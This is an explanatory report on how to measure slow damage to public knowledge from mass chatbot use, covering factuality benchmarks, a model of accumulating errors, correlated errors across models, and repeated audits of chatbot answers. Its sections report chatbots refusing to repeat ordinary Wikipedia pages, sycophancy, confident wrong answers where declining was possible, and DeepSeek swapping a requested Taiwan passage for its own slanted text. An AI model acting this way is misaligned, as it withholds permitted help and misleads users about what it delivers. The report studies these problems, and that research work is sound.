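# Measuring slow damage to public knowledge from widespread chatbot use

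## What is slow epistemic degradation, and what would count as evidence of it?

Epistemic degradation is a lasting fall in a population's ability to hold accurate beliefs, correct mistakes and produce new knowledge. Researchers have begun to ask whether widespread chatbot use could cause it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are conversational systems built on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. Their answers are mostly right, but the worry is that when a very large number of people rely on them for years, they could cause damage in amounts too small for any one user to notice.

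Suppose a student asks a chatbot to summarise a study in which teenagers who used their phones in bed slept about twenty minutes less than those who didn't. According to the summary, using a phone in bed makes teenagers sleep twenty minutes less. That is a slightly different claim, since some of the poor sleepers may have picked up their phones because they were already awake. The student puts the sentence in an essay and gets a good mark. A year later she reuses it in a newsletter for parents, a local reporter quotes the newsletter, and a school cites the article when it changes its rules. The claim may be true, but the school now believes it more firmly than the study warrants, and nobody along the way has noticed a problem.

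Cruder versions of this chain have already happened. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI and scientific discovery, describes how an apparently invented disease, "bixonimania", spread from preprints to chatbots' answers and then to human researchers. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell were more concerned with a subtler version. They called output "careless speech" if it is plausible, helpful and confident but contains inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information, and they argued that it does cumulative harm to science, education and shared social truth. They also conceded that these harms "resist easy quantification, measurement and mitigation". This is a problem for their argument, because it is hard to show that a harm exists if nobody can measure it.

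### Four things that could decline

The definition covers several abilities that can change independently, so it helps to split them into four parts that researchers can measure separately.

| Part | What to measure | What a decline would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of what is recorded | The share of statements in papers, textbooks, encyclopaedias and news that the best evidence supports | More wrong statements enter the record |
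| Skill without the tool | Scores on an unaided test, meaning one that people take without access to AI | People do worse than others of the same age and schooling did before |
| Variety | The spread of ideas, sources and wordings across a population | Many people cite the same few sources and make the same arguments |
| Capacity to correct errors | How many mistakes someone catches, and how long that takes | Mistakes survive longer and travel further |

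A class might hand in more accurate essays with a chatbot's help and then do worse in exams, in which case accuracy has gone up and skill has gone down. Variety of belief and the ability to correct errors can also fall while accuracy rises. If a thousand people each get one factual question in ten wrong, independently of one another, about nine hundred of them are right on any given question and can correct the rest. If all thousand instead rely on a single source that is wrong one time in fifty, each person is much better informed, but when the source is wrong, they are all wrong and no one in the group can correct the others.

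The capacity to correct errors probably matters most of the four, because a society that still catches its mistakes can recover from a period of inaccurate textbooks. This capacity is also the hardest to observe, since uncaught errors are missing from any count of errors.

### Hallucinations, subtle errors and disinformation

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a model, or a plausible reference to something that does not exist, such as a book that no one wrote. Some are easy to spot. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, describes how Google's AI Overview, the generated summary that appears with search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. A subtle error is a mistake small or plausible enough that an ordinary reader does not notice it, such as a dropped qualification, a date that is off by a year, or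 one school of thought presented as the consensus. The two categories overlap, since an invented statistic of about the right size is both a hallucination and a subtle error.

Wachter and colleagues hold that the main danger is subtle errors, which convince experts and laypeople alike, rather than obvious hallucinations. They trace these errors to two steps in how developers build the models, neither of which checks whether a statement is true. First, the model learns to produce wording that is common in its training text, which gives the popular version of a story an advantage over the careful one. Developers then tune the model with human ratings, and there is some evidence that raters prefer answers that sound assertive or agree with what they already think.

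That account dates from the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and the technology has improved since. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and in August 2025 OpenAI described its GPT-5 model as "significantly less likely to hallucinate" than earlier ones. Shao adds that models do better on subjects with plenty of good training text and a strong expert consensus. If chatbots make fewer errors, fewer should be passed on. But the effect on readers is less certain, because someone who has found the last two hundred answers correct has little reason to check the next one.

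A chatbot's subtle errors are misinformation but not disinformation, as Shao uses the terms. Misinformation is any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever its cause, and disinformation is the part of it that is intentionally false. A disinformation campaign has an author, a goal and a target audience, so investigators can look for the accounts that spread it, ask who paid for it, and study the people it reached. Chatbot errors have no author or agenda behind them, and they appear one at a time in private conversations, where fact-checkers never see them. The usual method of tracing a falsehood back to its source therefore doesn't work, and researchers have to look for effects in whole populations.

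### How many people use chatbots

OpenAI passed one billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), less than four years after it released ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Adam Fry, an OpenAI product lead, put the figure at 1.2 billion in early November. At a briefing covered in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, the company said it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February. More than 100 million of those users pay.

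Fry also said that people now put about one search-like query to ChatGPT for every five they put to Google. OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, so the ratio should be treated as a rough order of magnitude. Shao cites a 2025 survey in which at least 46% of people in the United States reported using AI tools to look for information. Another survey found that 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features while only 64% realised it. This makes exposure (what chatbots told a given person, how often and when) hard to measure by asking people.

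At this scale a tiny error rate produces a large number of errors. If 1.2 billion people each asked five factual questions a week, and one answer in two hundred contained a subtle mistake, chatbots would give 30 million such answers a week. Those rates are invented, and the total would not be evidence of degradation even if they were exact. It leaves out how many mistakes the same people would have picked up elsewhere and what happened to the errors, most of which probably went no further than the person who asked. A wrong answer about which shop to visit, for instance, does little harm beyond a wasted trip. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives the choice of a shop as an example of the simplest kind of offloading, which means letting an AI system settle what one believes, and it distinguishes epistemically benign cases from consequential ones.

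### How the damage could come about

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by about thirty researchers, makes the broadest case for concern. It defines epistemic risks as threats to people's shared ability to get their facts right, think clearly and keep their sources of information in good order, and it names three main mechanisms.

One is persuasion and manipulation. This includes deliberate misuse for political or commercial ends, which overlaps with disinformation, and unintended harm, such as the effects of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. Another is cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool. The last is feedback loops, in which people and AI systems draw on each other's output and the range of ideas narrows. Yang and colleagues expect the three to amplify one another. For example, people who are out of the habit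 of weighing arguments are presumably easier to persuade. Careless speech isn't listed separately, but it seems to do harm through offloading and feedback loops. A subtle error survives when readers leave the checking to the tool, and it spreads when other people and models pick it up.

The claim about offloading is the most open to dispute. Yang and colleagues say that AI enables it "in a qualitatively different way from previous technologies". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that any tool that does the work can reduce practice, and that conversational AI may extend this to a much wider range of activities, including writing, summarising, evaluating and planning. Measurement is needed to tell whether this is a difference in kind or only in breadth.

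Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes local from global epistemic threats. A local threat arises when an individual hands learning, understanding and reasoning over to a language model. A global threat is the effect of many people doing so at once, which leaves the whole body of human knowledge resting on weaker reasons. Each level affects the other. If enough lecturers stop asking students to explain their reasoning, a department's standards drop, and the next intake of students learns the lower standard as normal.

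Hila's argument applies even to accurate chatbots. Hila contrasts reflective knowledge, where a person grasps why something is true, with belief that merely comes from a reliable source. Everybody depends on reliable sources for most of what they know, but somebody has to do the reflective work in each field, and a tool that reliably supplies the right answer weakens the incentive to learn how to do it. On this view, chatbots could become more accurate every year while degradation continued. However, many people could lose the ability to check a statistical argument with no global effect, provided that the reviewers and statisticians who do the checking for everyone else kept theirs.

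### The case that chatbots improve public knowledge

Without a chatbot, people might ask someone else, rely on a forum post, a headline, or a half-remembered lesson from school, or go without an answer. Human writers presented correlations as causes long before chatbots existed, and a careless press release could have misled the school in the sleep example. If chatbots make fewer mistakes than the sources they replace, the record gets more accurate as people use them more, even though anyone who looks for chatbot errors will find many.

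Many of the writers who warn of harm accept some version of this. Yang and colleagues say that AI "could be an unprecedented lever for improving epistemics", though they do not expect this to happen by default. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a Google paper, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) discuss both the dangers of lost skills and "epistemic drift" and the prospect of teaching that adapts to each learner and wider access to specialist knowledge. They also point out that no one has time to master every subject, so people ordinarily rely on others for some of what they know. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) link the risk of lost skills to "unstructured delegation", which suggests that how people divide work with a chatbot matters as much as whether they use one.

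Theory is also inconclusive. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) corrects the reading that a widely shared economic model proves AI would destroy human knowledge. In the model, the shared stock of general knowledge collapses only if people sharply cut back their own efforts in response to AI and the AI's precision passes a certain threshold. Below that threshold, more precise AI brings gains. With other parameter values, the same equations produce capable AI alongside a thriving stock of common knowledge. Hila also allows that people and institutions may adjust, because they would have new incentives to reason things out if reliable knowledge began to stagnate.

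Degradation and improvement are therefore both hypotheses. Which is right depends on quantities that nobody can work out by reasoning alone, above all how much people reduce their effort when they have a good tool and how quickly institutions respond.

### What the evidence has to show

To support the hypothesis, a study has to find a change in an outcome that matters, such as more mistakes in textbooks, nurses losing the ability to work out a dose by hand, or false claims taking longer to correct. The amount of AI-written text and the number of chatbot errors are not such outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of large-scale risks, makes a similar point about information disorder. It recommends looking at the effects on coordination and response instead of treating the quantity of synthetic content as a sufficient measure of harm.

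The change also has to last. If students' marks dip for a year while teachers redesign their assignments and then recover, the dip is a temporary effect of adjustment. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) notes that there is little empirical work on how gradual, "boiling frog" harms from AI would play out, especially for individuals.

Finally, researchers have to measure the change against a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people or institutions without chatbots. Suppose reading scores in a school district fall by six points between 2022 and 2026. If they had already been falling by a point and a half a year since 2015, the earlier trend could explain the whole drop. Flat scores can also hide harm if they would otherwise have risen. Comparing heavy users with light users at one moment does not show what chatbots changed.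 A study by Gerlich, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, found that frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking, and that offloading statistically accounted for part of the link. But people who dislike effortful thinking may be more likely to use these tools.

The claim that chatbots are making the public better informed has to meet the same conditions. Studies tend to satisfy one at the expense of another. A randomised trial provides a clean comparison group, but seldom for longer than a few months. School records go back decades but lack such a group, because nobody assigned pupils to use or avoid chatbots.

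## Why do tests that grade single answers miss it?

Each time a new model comes out, developers and independent testers measure how often it gets facts wrong. Most use single-answer benchmarks, which score a model's replies one at a time against a key, with no user and no later consequences. Scores have risen a great deal in the past year, but this does not show that any damage to public knowledge is shrinking. The damage also depends on what people do with the answers, which these tests do not measure.

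### How a factuality benchmark works

A current example is AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025 (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An automated agent drew its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A second model marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect, and puts replies such as "I'm not certain" in a separate category. The model under test cannot search the web and is instructed to answer only if it is confident.

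If c answers are correct, p partially correct and i incorrect, and the model declines a questions, its score is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

A model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0, and so does one that declines every question. At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the highest score was 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest share of correct answers, at 39%. But when they didn't answer correctly, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining (81% of the time for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4).

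The leading scores are now far higher. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, so a comparison with the 2025 score of 4.8 probably understates the progress. If the company still calculates the score in the same way, the gap between 79 and 67 means that Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon does much better, giving wrong answers to 4% of the questions it doesn't get right.

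The 12% is not an estimate of how often people get wrong answers in everyday use, because the questions are meant to be hard for anyone but an expert and most people ask easier ones. The test also misses some kinds of error. Every question has one short, exact answer, such as a date, a name or a number, and the question-writing agent revises or removes ambiguous ones. A reply of "24.8" can't drop a qualification or present a correlation as a cause, so the test could not detect the mistake about phones and teenagers' sleep.

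### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks are cruder than AA-Omniscience, since they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), three of whose four authors work at OpenAI, argues that this helps to explain why hallucinations persist. If a model has a 30% chance of guessing an answer correctly, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that says "I don't know" when it is unsure will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, while the tenth may give partial credit for "I don't know". Developers tune their models to do well on such tests, and a few specialised hallucination tests are unlikely to outweigh their influence.

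They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability q then gains q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) points on average by answering, which is positive only if q is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. AA-Omniscience deducts one point, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. A model therefore still gains on average by answering questions it has a 60% chance of getting right, even though it will get four in ten of them wrong.

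Whether 50% is a sensible threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but that this is impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. Their framework also treats large and small errors alike. The reform could make chatbots more likely to say when they don't know something, which would be valuable, but the score still wouldn't measure what happens after someone reads the answer.

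### What happens after the answer

A benchmark would count the same wrong answer the same way whether the user soon forgets it or puts it on public display. Suppose a chatbot gives two people the same wrong year for a treaty. One is settling an argument over dinner and has forgotten the date by morning, while the other is writing a label for a museum display that will stay up for ten years.

The museum's error does harm only if the curator fails to check the date. How long the error lasts depends on whether a visitor notices and writes in. If curators elsewhere have asked the same chatbot, their labels may all give the same wrong year, and a visitor who compares them will become more confident in it. The harm also depends on what the curator would have done without the chatbot. She might have copied the date from an old guidebook that was also wrong, in which case the chatbot has made nothing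 worse. Researchers try to settle this last point with experiments that compare chatbots with web search.

The number of people asking also matters. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in late 2023 and 700 million by August 2025. It now has about 1.2 billion. If each person asks as many questions as before, the error rate has to fall to a twelfth of its 2023 level to keep the number of wrong answers constant.

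### A simple model of errors in the record

A small model shows how these quantities combine. It is an illustration, and all the numbers in it are invented. Suppose the members of some profession receive N chatbot answers a month, of which a share e are wrong. People adopt a share u of the wrong answers unchecked into something lasting, such as a textbook, a guideline or a museum label. Each month someone finds and corrects a share r of the errors already there. If S(t) is the stock of errors in month t, then

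S(t+1) = (1 − r)S(t) + N·e·u.

The stock stops growing when corrections match new arrivals, so that r·S = N·e·u. It therefore settles at N·e·u/r.

If chatbots give a million answers a month, 1% of those answers contain an error, and 2% of the errors are adopted, then 200 new errors enter public knowledge each month. If 5% of the accumulated errors are corrected each month, the total eventually levels off at 4,000. Starting from zero, it reaches about 1,800 after one year and 2,800 after two, so a survey in the first year would find less than half of the eventual total.

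| Scenario | Answers a month (N) | Error rate (e) | Share adopted (u) | Share corrected a month (r) | Settled stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 1% | 2% | 5% | 4,000 |
| Error rate halves | 1 million | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 2,000 |
| Error rate halves, use triples | 3 million | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 6,000 |
| As above, and people check less | 3 million | 0.5% | 3% | 5% | 9,000 |
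| Starting point, but correction slows | 1 million | 1% | 2% | 2.5% | 8,000 |

In the third scenario, the model would make half as many mistakes on a benchmark, but the stock of errors would still grow by half. In the last scenario, its benchmark score would stay the same while the stock doubled.

A larger stock of uncorrected errors doesn't always mean a less accurate record. If use triples, people presumably also adopt about three times as many correct answers, and the share of chatbot-derived statements that are wrong falls. That share matters to a reader who looks up one fact, but the people who correct errors have to deal with the total number. If they can correct at most 250 a month, they can keep up with the 200 that arrive at the starting point. The third scenario brings 300, so the stock grows by at least 50 a month without levelling off.

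The model also leaves out the errors that people would have picked up elsewhere. Suppose the sources that chatbots replace had an error rate of 3%, and people adopted 1% of those errors. At the original level of use, those sources would have added 300 errors a month to the record, compared with the chatbot's 200, so chatbots would be making the record more accurate than it would otherwise have been. Whether chatbots help or harm the record depends on which adds more errors, and a benchmark measures only one of the factors that determine the chatbot's total.

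### When many people get the same error

People can correct one another's errors if these are independent but not if everyone shares them, and most real cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose that n sources each have a probability p of being wrong about a question, and that ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always fail together. The average error of the group, meaning the share of sources that are wrong on a given question, then has a variance of

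p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Adding sources shrinks the second term in the brackets but does not change the first. If p is 10% and the errors are independent, the standard deviation falls from about 9 percentage points with ten sources to 1 with a thousand, and the majority is practically always right. If ρ is 0.4, the same increase in sources lowers the standard deviation only from 20 points to 19.

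Measured correlations between different companies' models are close to that level. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked how the second related to the first. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent sources. Adding more such models could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent sources on this and two similar tasks. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, which would have been almost impossible if their errors were independent. But the answer key was the majority view of a hundred people, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

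Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found similar correlations, between 0.38 and 0.46, among fifteen models on questions with firmer answers. In a larger pool, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict.

Two chatbots that give the same wrong answer are more dangerous than two that give different wrong answers, because a reader who asks both and gets two different dates knows that something is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this in multiple-choice tests. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on another, where random choice would give 13%. More accurate models tended to share more of their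 errors, even when they came from different companies. These were older models, but if the pattern still holds, ρ would tend to rise with benchmark scores.

Asking a second company's chatbot may be a weaker check than it seems. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of open-weight models judge the same true and false claims. When they read each model's verdict from its internal activity, choosing the two models from different families lowered the correlation, ρ, from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in another set-up it rose slightly. This is because, by their formula, two models that each accept a share p of false claims will both accept a share p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 10%, cutting ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces that share from 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving p instead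 reduces it to 2.0%. This is a point in favour of benchmarks that grade single answers, since lowering the error rate of two chatbots can reduce their shared errors more than choosing them from different companies.

People who all use the same chatbot presumably share more errors than any of these pairs. The developer could correct a shared error for every user at once, but the textbooks and labels that already contain it would stay wrong.

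### Why better accuracy can reduce checking

So far we have treated e and u as independent, but a lower error rate gives people less reason to check. Suppose that checking an answer takes three minutes and that an undetected mistake wastes an hour of the user's time. Checking then saves her time only if more than 5% of answers are wrong. If her chatbot is wrong 8% of the time, she checks every answer and, provided her checks are reliable, catches every error. When she switches to a better chatbot that is wrong 2% of the time, she sensibly stops checking, so 2% of the answers she uses are wrong. She saves time overall, but the people who later rely on her work are worse off, and she doesn't count their losses when deciding whether to check.

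Actual users may not weigh the trade-offs this neatly. Research reviewed in *New sources of inaccuracy?* suggests that people judge AI answers by fluency, tone and apparent authority, and often overlook accuracy when nobody corrects them. If so, they may check too little from the start, and a better model would simply pass on fewer errors. The review leaves the effect of hallucinations on checking to future research.

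In the closest experiment, which didn't use a chatbot, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*) gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality to help them assess job applications. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the weaker AI. This shows that a drop in attention can outweigh an improvement in the tool. It doesn't show how often this happens, and recruiters assessing CVs in an experiment may behave differently from someone asking a chatbot about a drug dose. To find out whether chatbot users do the same, researchers would have to vary a chatbot's error rate, let users decide whether to check its answers, and count the errors in their finished work.

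### Evaluation beyond the model

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes evaluating AI in three layers. The capability layer covers what a system produces when tested on its own. The human interaction layer covers what happens to the people who use it, and the systemic layer covers effects on institutions and society. In the museum example, these would be the wrong date, the curator's decision to trust it, and the accuracy of museum labels across the country. Weidinger and her colleagues reviewed the evaluations available at the time and found that most belonged to the capability layer.

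Researchers have since done a lot of work in the second layer, including trials that test what people can do once the chatbot is gone. Routine testing has changed less. None of the roughly forty evaluations that Artificial Analysis lists measures what a human user knows or does afterwards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, relies on AA-Omniscience and a similar hallucination leaderboard for factuality, and it describes its chapter on responsible AI as "limited by persistent gaps in measurement". The systemic layer remains the least developed, partly because nobody can test for systemic effects before a model's release.

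Benchmarks are still necessary because any estimate of the stock of errors needs a value for e, and a fixed set of questions is an easy, repeatable way to see whether e is changing. Tracking e could also help identify causes. If a new model halves the error rate and the flow of new mistakes into some body of writing falls soon afterwards, chatbots were probably supplying many of them. If the flow doesn't change, the mistakes may come from somewhere else, or people may have begun to check less. To make this comparison, researchers need the error rate on questions people ask in practice, with web search switched on. Audits of chatbots' news answers come closer to measuring that rate than a quiz about coal coke does.

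## How can researchers record what chatbots tell people over time?

Anyone can go to a library and read what British newspapers said about vaccines in 2003, but nobody can look up past chatbot answers in the same way, because answers differ from one user to the next, developers change the models without notice, and no public archive keeps the conversations. If a survey in 2030 finds that many people share a wrong belief about a medicine, researchers won't be able to check whether chatbots were repeating it in 2026 unless someone was recording the answers at the time.

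Two kinds of record would help: chatbots' answers to questions that researchers ask repeatedly, and data on what real users ask. Suppose n people ask a certain question in a given week, and a share p of them get an answer containing a particular false claim. The number of people exposed to the claim is n × p, added up over all the questions that might produce it. Researchers can estimate p from the answers they collect, but they need the user data to estimate n.

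### Four obstacles

In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) sum up the difficulties with the mnemonic DEEP (dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalised).

Chatbot answers change partly because models generate text with some randomness, so the same question can get two different answers within a minute. The web pages that a chatbot consults also change, and developers adjust models and their standing instructions without always announcing it. Many answers also vanish. Google's AI Overview is gone once the user closes the page, and so is a ChatGPT conversation if the user wasn't logged in. Companies hold the histories that survive, and even those don't show how a model would have answered questions that nobody asked it at the time.

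The models also run alongside other software, such as filters that block certain prompts and replies, and a phone may run a smaller model than a website does. Testing the model alone can therefore give different results from testing the product. Finally, chatbots personalise their answers. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory feature in 2024 and its main competitors followed, so a nurse and a teenager who ask about the same drug may now get different replies.

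Metaxa and Engler conclude that one-off audits are not enough. They want longitudinal monitoring, in which researchers ask chatbots the same questions every day or week for years and keep the replies.

### AI Watchman

Metaxa helped to build such a system, called AI Watchman, which Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. It tracks refusals, meaning cases where a model declines to do what the user asked. These are easier for software to detect than errors. The system works as follows:

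1. The researchers chose 421 topics. Most come from the subjects that the Pew Research Center studies, and 20 are topics that censors in China often suppress.
2. They matched the topics to 3,121 Wikipedia pages, saved one fixed version of each page, and translated it into Chinese by machine.
3. Every two weeks, a server sends each page to two OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5) and to DeepSeek's chatbot, with the instruction "repeat after me". It also sends the pages to OpenAI's content filter once a week.
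4. A program searches the replies for error codes and for phrases such as "I can't repeat". If a GPT model objects to the length of a page, the program tries again with a shorter version.
5. A public website plots the share of pages refused in each category by date, and visitors can open the individual replies.

Because the text never changes, a change in the refusal rate must come from the model, the software around it or chance. In the summer of 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek refused between 2% and 3% of all the pages. On topics sensitive in China, it refused about 31%, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.

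The system also detected two changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one topic about Israel rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication. According to Metaxa and Engler, the rate returned to its earlier level a week later. These changes are smaller than the percentages suggest, because each topic has at most ten pages and the abortion spike consisted of two pages.

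To see whether chance could explain the abortion results, Dai and colleagues reran some pages 100 times each on GPT-4.1, whose refusals on the subject had also risen. The model explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and was evasive the other 12. It never refused the control, an unrelated page called "Skilled worker". But it refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the researchers had never recorded a refusal of that page in their regular rounds. A single query can evidently fail to detect a refusal that occurs three times out of four.

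Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals on abortion probably did increase, but said they could only speculate about why. The patterns might reflect a policy change, an unrelated update or random variation. The reruns also came after the spike, so there is no set of 100 from before it to compare them with.

More runs per page would make the estimates more precise. If a model refuses a page 75% of the time, an estimate from n runs has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/n), which is about 10 percentage points for 20 runs and 4 for 100. Metaxa and Engler recommend 15 to 25 runs per prompt. But the cost is a problem. Dai and colleagues estimated that running every page once a week for a year would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 for the three models. With 20 runs per page, it would cost more than $220,000.

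A low refusal rate can hide replies that don't give users what they asked for. GPT-5 often offers a summary or a trimmed version instead of refusing outright. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat a passage about Taiwan, it produced different text that called the island an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman doesn't count such replies as refusals, so some of the drop in refusals between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 may come from a change in how the models decline. The system only tests whether models will repeat text, so it can't show whether their own answers are true.

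### Repeated audits of news answers

Checking whether chatbot answers are true takes people who know the subject, and news organisations have done much of this work. A BBC study published in February 2025 evaluated 362 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found significant issues in 51% of them. The German broadcaster DW reported that almost a fifth of the study's answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors.

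The BBC then ran a larger round with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of the same four assistants a shared set of 30 questions in May and June 2025. Journalists scored 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer distinguished opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added a slant that its source lacked. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues.

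They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing (31%), which includes giving no source at all, so an answer could be counted without being false. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20%. Some of these were glaring, as when three assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death. Others were subtle, as when ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience" but its source had suggested that he lacked "preparation".

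The broadcasters have a stake in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. They also told the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible. Few ordinary users would do this, and it may have produced some of the sourcing problems.

For the BBC's answers alone, the share with significant issues fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second, which had 237 answers. If we treat the answers as independent, that drop is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop in significant accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. But the BBC also changed the questions between rounds and switched from business or paid versions of three assistants to free ones. If the free versions were worse, the comparison understates the improvement.

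The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still quoted the figures from October 2025.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has a longer series of chatbot tests. It tests every chatbot on ten false claims in circulation, using three styles of prompt for each claim, according to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025). The first two rows of the table below come from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), and the other rows are calculated from them.

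| Share of replies | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Rejected the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| False share of the answers given | 26% | 35% |

The headline of Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) is correct, but chatbots also rejected false claims more often than before. The article notes that developers had meanwhile given chatbots access to the web and made them less likely to decline to answer. Whether users were better off depends on what they found elsewhere when a chatbot gave no answer.

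The series also fluctuates. In July 2025, 20% of replies repeated a false claim, 15 points below the August figure, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). Such a change isn't surprising with only ten claims in each round. Suppose most chatbots repeat some claims and almost none repeat others, so that the failure rate has a standard deviation of 30 points across claims. The average of ten claims then has a standard error of 30/√10, or about 9.5 points, however many chatbots NewsGuard tests. Two rounds could easily differ by 13 points without any change in the chatbots.

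By January 2026 the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). In July, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested six chatbots on 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran, asking each chatbot a neutral and a leading question about every narrative. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, a reply had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion.

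NPR also ran the questions through search engines, which gives some idea of what people would have seen without a chatbot. Chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, while the AI summaries above those results did so more often. Google objected that such queries are rare. That is a good reason not to treat the results as an everyday error rate, but it doesn't undermine the comparison with search on these questions.

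The UK charity Full Fact began a more frequent audit in 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored by hand the replies to 22 of those questions. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation about the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented old figures as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

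### When the questions or the models change

If an auditor repeats the same questions, developers can fix those answers without improving any others. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries its Bing search engine had failed, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses too. If NPR asked the same questions again, the scores would improve even if no other answers had changed. Questions about the news also go out of date.

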